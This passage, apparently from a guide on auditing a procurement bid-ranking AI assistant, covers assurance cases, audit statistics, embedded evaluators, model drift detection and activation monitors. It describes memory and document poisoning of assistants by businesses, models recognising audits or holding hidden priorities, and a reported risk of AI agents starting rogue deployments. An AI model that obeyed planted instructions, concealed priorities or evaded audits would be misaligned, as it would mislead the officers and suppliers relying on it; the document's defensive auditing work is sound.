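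The office's main claim might be that, for pump and valve tenders above €50,000, the tested version of the assistant scores bids on price, technical quality and delivery time, and that neither the supplier's country nor any undisclosed interest moves the scores beyond the agreed limits. Five premises support this claim.

| Premise | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
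| The running system is the tested one | Signed weights, hashes of the system prompt and document store, access logs | The vendor reports truthfully on the parts it hosts | A hash that no longer matches |
| The tender criteria affect the score as they should | Bids with changed prices, pump efficiency and delivery times | Future tenders resemble past ones | A new kind of tender, such as one for leased pumps |
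| The country's effect stays within its limit | Paired bids | The edited bids contain no clue to the original country | Another model guesses the original country more often than chance |
| Instructions take precedence in the agreed order | Tests of all ten conflicts | The office has seen the whole system prompt | A sentence planted in a bid raises its score |
| No undisclosed interest affects the score | Bids with possible beneficiaries' names swapped, an open-ended audit, training records | The list of beneficiaries is complete, and the model behaves the same in tests as in use | The model can nearly always tell a test from real work |

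All five premises have to hold. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls this a *complementary* argument, because each premise covers a part of the claim. If the office is 95% confident in each premise and the errors are independent, its confidence that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If the errors are related, the figure could be from 75% to 95%. The office should therefore use its next week of testing to check the weakest premise, which is probably the last one.

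The final column lists *defeaters*, reasons the argument might fail. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record for each one, with the reason for raising it, the assumption behind it and its severity. For the third premise, a card might include the facts that many bids cite a national pump standard, that the auditor assumed a model would not associate the standard with a country, and that a wrong assumption would invalidate every paired test. If the office dismisses the defeater, it should record why, so a reviewer can check the reasoning. *Defeater Cards* also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably objections so weak that answering them only makes a case look stronger.

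### When agreement between methods counts

Several methods can also support the same premise, so that one can compensate if another fails. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* calls this an *alternative* argument. Its example is a system with both conclusive tests and formal verification (a mathematical proof about a program). If the tests turn out to be worthless, the proof still gives some confidence.

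Combining methods works only if they fail for different reasons. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) accumulates confidence from independent evidence but averages it when the evidence is dependent. Two dependent results that each justify 80% confidence therefore justify only 80% together.

Suppose an auditor uses one language model both to edit the paired bids and to search the audited model's chains of thought for references to the country. This model lacks the information that suppliers from only one country use a certain pump standard. It therefore leaves the standard in the "domestic" copies, so both copies look foreign and receive the same score. It also does not count a complaint about "unfamiliar certification" as a reference to the country. Both methods find nothing because of the same gap, so their results are not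 two independent confirmations. Running the same bid pairs on the audited model as it was before the vendor's training would repeat the mistake, but searching the vendor's fine-tuning examples would not, because that search does not use the edited bids.

*SCAFFOLD* (2026) discusses a similar problem, in which one model writes a set of instructions for an AI agent, infers what they should achieve, makes up examples and judges the results. It illustrates the loss with a standard formula for the number of independent results that n equally correlated results are worth:

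n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four results with a correlation ρ of 0.6 are equivalent to 4/(1 + 3ρ) = 4/2.8, or about 1.4, independent results. An auditor rarely knows the correlation, so she usually cannot apply this formula directly. She can still record who produced each result, with which model and from which data. Different origins do not prove independence, however, since two companies' models may have learned the same prejudice from the same web pages.

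### What a clean audit is worth

The last premise, that no undisclosed interest affects the score, depends on an audit that can miss things. The following calculation shows how much a clean result should reassure the office. All its inputs are assumptions: 2% of comparable assistants have a hidden priority, the audit finds a hidden priority 58% of the time, and it raises a false alarm for 5% of assistants without one. Out of 10,000 assistants, the audit would give these results:

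| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden priority | 116 | 84 | 200 |
| No hidden priority | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 606 | 9,394 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,394 assistants with a clean result, 84 have a hidden priority, so a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden priority from 2% to about 0.9%. An alarm raises it to 116/606, or about 19%. An alarm is still more likely to be false than true, so the office should follow up with a paired test before it accuses anyone.

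A second clean audit with the same rates and independent errors would lower the chance to about 0.4%. If the second audit tends to miss the same things as the first, and would find only 10% of what the first missed, the chance stays near 0.85%.

The prior matters just as much. If it were 20%, perhaps because the vendor also sells to one of the bidders, a clean audit would lower the probability of a hidden priority to about 10%. Nobody has measured how common hidden priorities are in commercial products, so the office should repeat the calculation with several priors.

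The 58% is the best success rate on AuditBench, and the office has no reason to assume its own auditor would do as well. The benchmark scored guesses leniently and used only models with planted behaviours, while a real vendor's model might have a subtler flaw or detect that it is being audited. AuditBench also provides no false-alarm rate, so the 5% is invented. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test.

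If the true detection rate were 10%, a clean audit would lower the 2% only to 1.9%. A blind game with copies of the office's own assistant would give a more relevant detection rate.

### Rules for deciding

The office can multiply the remaining chance of a hidden priority by what it would cost, and compare the result with the assistant's savings. Suppose the assistant saves €50,000 a year, and a hidden priority would cost €2 million a year in badly awarded contracts. The two balance when the chance is 50,000/2,000,000, or 2.5%. At 0.9% the office could go ahead, while at 19% it should investigate first. It should not weigh savings against a breach of law, such as a country penalty that procurement law forbids.

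Input tests are enough when the claim names the factor, the office controls the whole input, the test cases come from real work and the model cannot easily recognise them as tests. The claim about the supplier's country can meet all these conditions. If thousands of realistic pairs show no effect above the limit, the office does not need to know how the model calculates the score.

A decision needs evidence from activations or training data when nobody can name the factor or what triggers it, when the model recognises the tests, or when the vendor may be altering answers. This evidence should count only if someone has changed the internal state and seen the output change as predicted, or has retrained the model without the suspect data. A clean internal result cannot cancel a failed input test. If paired bids reveal a penalty based on country but an attribution graph shows no trace of the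 country, the graph is incomplete.

If the case holds for only some uses, the office can narrow the assistant's role. The assistant could copy each bid's price, pump efficiency and delivery time into a table and leave the scoring to officers, who can check every entry against the bid. Or it could rank bids only for small tenders. Having an officer approve each ranking adds less protection than it seems to, because officers would rarely notice a small penalty. A better check is to have officers score a random tenth of the bids before seeing the assistant's scores.

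The office should not use the assistant for ranking if it fails a limit and the vendor cannot fix the problem, or if the vendor refuses the access needed to check an essential claim. *SCAFFOLD* treats a missing or inconclusive test as uncertainty. The office should write the same rule into its tender for the assistant so that a vendor cannot gain by refusing to be tested.

### Who should judge

Developers know their models best, and they have the weights, the data and the engineers. Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's foreign-language answers to faulty training examples, which an outsider could hardly have done. But a developer loses sales if its audit goes badly, and readers cannot tell what the developer left out.

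One remedy is for an outsider to review the developer's audit. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not very robust ones. The companies would have had little reason to publish that judgement themselves.

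Embedded evaluators go further by working inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. This point about timing is sound, although Apollo Research had an interest in the conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator.

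In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But unnamed sources told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

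Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, also raised doubts. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and each expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet settled standards for access, reporting or funding.

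On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to subvert oversight, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than auditing.

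| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages, and OpenAI must join in before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
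| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential material, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the promise an "awkward overpromise", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that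 it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics are right about the present arrangement, judging by the published terms.

Even when evaluators have good access, readers may not be able to check their findings. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, based on internal data and interviews. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post in which the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check.

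For the purchasing office, these assessments are mainly relevant to the premise about undisclosed interests. They don't cover tenders or examine what a vendor has added to the model. The office would get better evidence about the country penalty by choosing and paying an outside tester who can query the finished product. Whoever does the work should disclose who paid for it, who chose the questions, what the vendor withheld and what other business they have with the vendor.

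Government bodies can demand access that a buyer cannot, but they have interests of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the US executive branch has strong reason to look for models that favour a developer or a foreign state, but little reason to look for ones that favour the executive itself. Every US institution now able to evaluate models for the government belongs to that branch, which also buys AI companies' products, licenses exports of their chips and enforces antitrust law. A company might therefore cater to officials' preferences without being asked. The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in another body similarly insulated from the executive.

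The argument is based on incentives and includes no example of a model that was loyal to an official. The remedy is also incomplete, because a congressional majority may belong to the president's party, and the foundation itself notes that the access an evaluator needs can also be used to shape a model. But the conflict of interest is real and exists on a smaller scale in any ministry. If a minister might favour a certain supplier, that supplier belongs on the list of possible beneficiaries, and someone outside the ministry should run the test.

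### What supervisors require

Banks have had to justify their models to supervisors for longer than most organisations. On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, summarises the new guidance, which covers testing, validation of a model's conceptual soundness, analysis of its results, monitoring and vendors' products. All of these would suit the bid-ranking assistant, but the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

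The guidance is also not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A US bank that ranks loan applicants with a conventional statistical model can follow this guidance when validating the model, but the guidance does not cover a language model used for the same task. Laws against discrimination in lending apply in both cases. The agencies also planned a request for information on banks' use of AI.

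The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines models more broadly in Supervisory Statement SS1/23, which it published in 2023 and which took effect in May 2024. The US guidance defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, while the UK definition also includes qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model that writes recommendations. The statement applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using internal models. The PRA expects these banks to list their models, rank them by risk and have people independent of the developers validate them, but it leaves the choice of validation tests to each bank. When a bank rates the complexity of a newer technique, it may consider how explainable the model is and whether its data or designers could have introduced bias.

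The EU's AI Act regulates AI by use instead of by industry. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, the developer must make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, these duties begin in December 2027 for most listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list does not include ranking companies' bids, so the purchasing office probably could not rely on these duties even after they begin.

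Other transparency duties already apply. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. Developers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to companies that build on the models and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation could help the office's vendor understand the model's known limitations. The summary describes the main sources of training data, so it might show that the developer used news archives, but it would not show whether the archives' coverage of one country's manufacturers lowers a score.

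## Keeping the finding valid after deployment

The first premise of the office's assurance case is that the running system is the one the auditor tested. A change to the system's weights, instructions, tools, documents or memory can make that premise false. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that changing only the software around a model changed its compliance with banking conduct rules, and that the effect varied across models. A finding may therefore stop being valid even if the model's name and weights stay the same.

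| Part | How it can change without notice | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider serves a newer or cheaper version under the same name | Attestation, or a statistical test of the answers |
| System prompt | The provider or vendor edits a line | Hash of the full text |
| Tools | A data supplier revises its risk grades | Fixed requests with known outputs |
| Document store | A colleague or an automatic feed adds a file | List of file hashes, and fixed searches |
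| Memory | The assistant saves a remark from an earlier session | Export of the saved entries, and the same bids with memory off |

### Version pinning and attestation

Many providers let customers request a fixed version of a model instead of the newest one. The office's contract should require this *version pinning*, because it gives the office time to retest before an upgrade. But customers have to trust the provider to keep the version fixed, because they cannot see which weights produced an answer.

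*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how stable model services are. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. They identified 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable, and none affected OpenAI's 19 services. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, and two providers declined to give details when contacted.

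Pinning the weights also does not prevent someone from changing the system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

*Cryptographic attestation* gives the office evidence in place of the provider's promise. In one form, a protected processor computes a hash of the software and weights it has loaded, then signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The office compares that hash with the one in the audit report. It should ask for the hash to cover the system prompt and search settings as well. Another form, a zero-knowledge proof, shows that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. According to Chauvin and colleagues, one such system needs several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters,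 which is far too slow for a busy service. A faster method, TOPLOC, still requires the provider's cooperation.

### Testing whether the served model is the same

Without attestation, the office can compare the service's answers with earlier ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers:

1. Choose 25 prompts and collect about ten answers to each from a trusted reference. For an open-weight model, this can be a copy that the auditor runs herself. For a closed model, it has to be the same service on the day of the audit.
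2. Later, collect the same number of answers from the live service, with the same settings.
3. For every two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Add the average count within the reference answers to the average within the live answers, and subtract twice the average between the two groups.
5. Shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate. Raise an alarm if the real result exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

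Suppose two answers from the same group match at 12 positions on average, in each of the two groups, but two answers from different groups match at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model has not changed, all three averages should be about equal, and the result should be close to zero.

The changes tested were hidden watermarks and *quantisation* (storing the weights less precisely to save money). With 250 answers of up to 50 tokens from each side and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a change, was 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect the mildest quantisation. When Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services for four Llama models in summer 2024, 11 of the services differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

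Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for this test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantised models scored nearly the same as the originals.

An alarm does not prove fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers choose their own default system prompts, software and rules for picking tokens, usually without documenting them. Any of these can make the answers differ from those of the auditor's reference copy. The office should still rerun its paired bids after an alarm, because even an honest change can affect the scores.

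A pass is also limited evidence. A dishonest provider might send only a small share of requests to a cheaper model, which *API-TAIL* describes as the hard case. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider might also recognise unusual test prompts and route them to the right model, so the office should write prompts that resemble its ordinary work. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial model services, cautions that a pass covers only the samples tested and does not certify the service.

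### A daily drift alarm

A cheaper test uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the model's response. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At a temperature of zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but a few sometimes produce one token and sometimes another because the two are tied in probability. Even a small change to the model's weights tends to break the tie. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these prompts *border inputs* and found at least one for 78% of the 131 services they searched.

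Suppose the office sends a border input 50 times on the day of the audit and gets each of two tokens about half the time. Every morning after that, it sends the prompt ten times and raises an alarm if only one of the tokens appears. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is

2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512, or about 0.2%

Over a year of daily tests, the office should expect 365/512, or about 0.7, false alarms. If it repeats the ten requests after each alarm and acts only when the second batch also fails, it should expect about one false alarm every 700 years. If a change to the model leaves only one of the tokens possible, both batches will fail on the first morning.

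These figures assume an even split and independent answers. If an unchanged model gives one token 90% of the time, about 35% of ten-request batches will contain only that token. Before relying on the alarm, the office should therefore run it on the audited system for a few weeks and count the false alarms.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched the public log of Together AI, a provider that had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly monitoring with five prompts, each sent three times, would cost about $2 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their method detected changes with an AUROC of 0.9, while Gao and colleagues' test reached 0.61 at the same cost.

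The alarm works on the model's own interface, so the office may need its vendor to run the alarm. Some changes are also hard to detect. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, every method tested had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. The office therefore still needs the paired bids when the alarm detects no change.

### Planted documents and memory entries

An unchanged model can rank bids differently if someone changes what it reads. A supplier could get a flattering report into the document store, or add text to its website that is addressed to AI assistants and hidden from human visitors. An entry in the assistant's memory can have a longer effect, because the software may add it to the input in every later session.

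Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant such entries for advertising. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a prewritten request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. In 60 days of email traffic, the researchers identified 50 different requests of this kind from 31 legitimate businesses, including financial, health and legal ones.

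Microsoft counted attempts to bias recommendations, so its findings show that businesses have tried this but not how often it works. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

The office can check each source of information separately. It can record who added each file to the document store and when, and repeat the removal test whenever a new file names a supplier. The software should save the text the assistant received from each web page, because the page may change later. An officer can read the entries saved in the assistant's memory and delete any she does not recognise. She can also submit the same bids from a new account with no memory. If the scores differ between the two accounts by more than they vary across repeated runs on one account, the saved entries are the likely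 cause.

Microsoft also recommends searching email and web logs for links that open an AI assistant and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". It suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but this is a weaker check.

### How often chatbots repeat planted propaganda

Governments also publish false stories that assistants may find and repeat. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026 they asked six popular chatbots, all with web access, the 30 questions.

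On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left a story unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries above search results did so more often still. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories they covered. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context.

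Earlier tests by NewsGuard produced worse results. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading tools repeated false claims in the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for 11 tools in January 2026. These tests used different tools, claims and scoring from the July experiment, so the figures do not show that chatbots have since improved.

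Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful answers did. This doesn't prove that the sources caused the failures, because some stories may have had little reliable coverage. In a working paper cited by NPR, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A small pump maker may have so little press coverage that a few planted articles make up most of what a search returns.

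A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. A study in *Nature* found that models described China's government more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese than in English. If officers use the assistant in several languages, the office should test it in each.

### A schedule for repeated tests

The thresholds below are examples. The office should set its own when it accepts the assistant, so that later results don't influence the choice.

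| When | Test | Reopen the audit if |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Hashes of the prompt and document store, and the drift alarm | A hash changes without explanation, or two batches in a row fail |
| Every month and after every known change | A fixed set of paired bids, and the ten conflict tests | The country's effect exceeds its threshold, or an instruction loses its agreed precedence |
| Every quarter | New pairs made from recent tenders | The effect exceeds its limit, or is clearly larger than in the fixed set |
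| A new model or a new kind of tender | All the original tests | Always |

Results on the fixed set are comparable because the bids are the same each time and only the system can have changed. Suppose that changing the country lowered scores by 0.1 points on average at acceptance, and the monthly measurement has a standard error of 0.1. A threshold three standard errors above the accepted value is 0.4 points. If chance errors follow a normal distribution, an unchanged system will cross it in about 0.13% of tests, or about once in 60 years of monthly testing. If the effect rises to 0.5 points, the office has an 84% chance of detecting it in the first month and a 97% chance within two.

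But a vendor can tune its product to a fixed set, or correct only the answers that failed. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. Repeating those 30 questions would give better results but wouldn't show how the products handle other false stories. The office therefore needs new, confidential pairs. If the country lowers scores by 0.1 points in the fixed set and 0.8 in the new one, either the vendor has tuned the product or recent tenders differ from the old ones.

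The interval between tests should depend on how many decisions the office could review after a failed test. If it awards a contract every week and tests monthly, a failed test puts about four awards in doubt. Officers would have to score those bids again themselves.

### Monitoring activations before a tool call

Scheduled tests cannot catch an error in today's tender, but a monitor that reads the model's activations might. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Tatsat and Shater, two researchers at the bank Barclays, describe such a monitor for AI agents, which complete a task in several steps and can call tools at each one. For example, it might warn that the bid-ranking assistant is about to score a foreign bid without using the currency converter. The monitor works as follows:

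1. Just before the agent acts, average its activations over the last 32 tokens at several layers.
2. Convert the averages into features with existing sparse autoencoders.
3. Use one linear probe to estimate whether the step requires a tool, and another to rate the risk of the next tool action as low, medium or high.
4. Let the action proceed, send it to a person for review, or block it.

Tatsat and Shater trained the probes on recorded tasks from Nvidia and tested them on other tasks from the same collection, using two open-weight models. The third row of the table follows from their published counts.

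| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps correctly classified as needing a tool or not | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool actions given the right risk rating | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Right ratings if every action were called low-risk | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk actions rated high | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

The risk probe's accuracy looks high only because most actions were low-risk. Still, it identified about 70% of the high-risk actions, while a monitor that always answered "low" would identify none. The risk levels came from keyword lists, so a bank would first have to define risk for its own tools.

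The tool probe was most useful for finding missed tool calls. When GPT-OSS replayed 760 tasks, it made no tool call in 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these misses. But in the main test, the probe also wrongly flagged 23% of the steps that needed no tool, so reviewers would face many false alarms in a long task.

Ordinary probes on the raw activations were more accurate in the main test, but Tatsat and Shater kept the autoencoders because they let a reviewer see which features triggered a warning. But the labels of the leading features for tool use included "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which describe the text more than any decision to call a tool. Removing ten features reversed 4 of 10 probe decisions for GPT-OSS. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that this tests what the monitor relies on, not what makes the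 model call a tool.

On a separate benchmark, the tool probe matched the correct answer in 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma, but Tatsat and Shater concluded that its thresholds needed recalibrating for new tools. They also warned that features may differ between versions of a model. A vendor that updates the weights would therefore have to revalidate both the monitor and the assistant.
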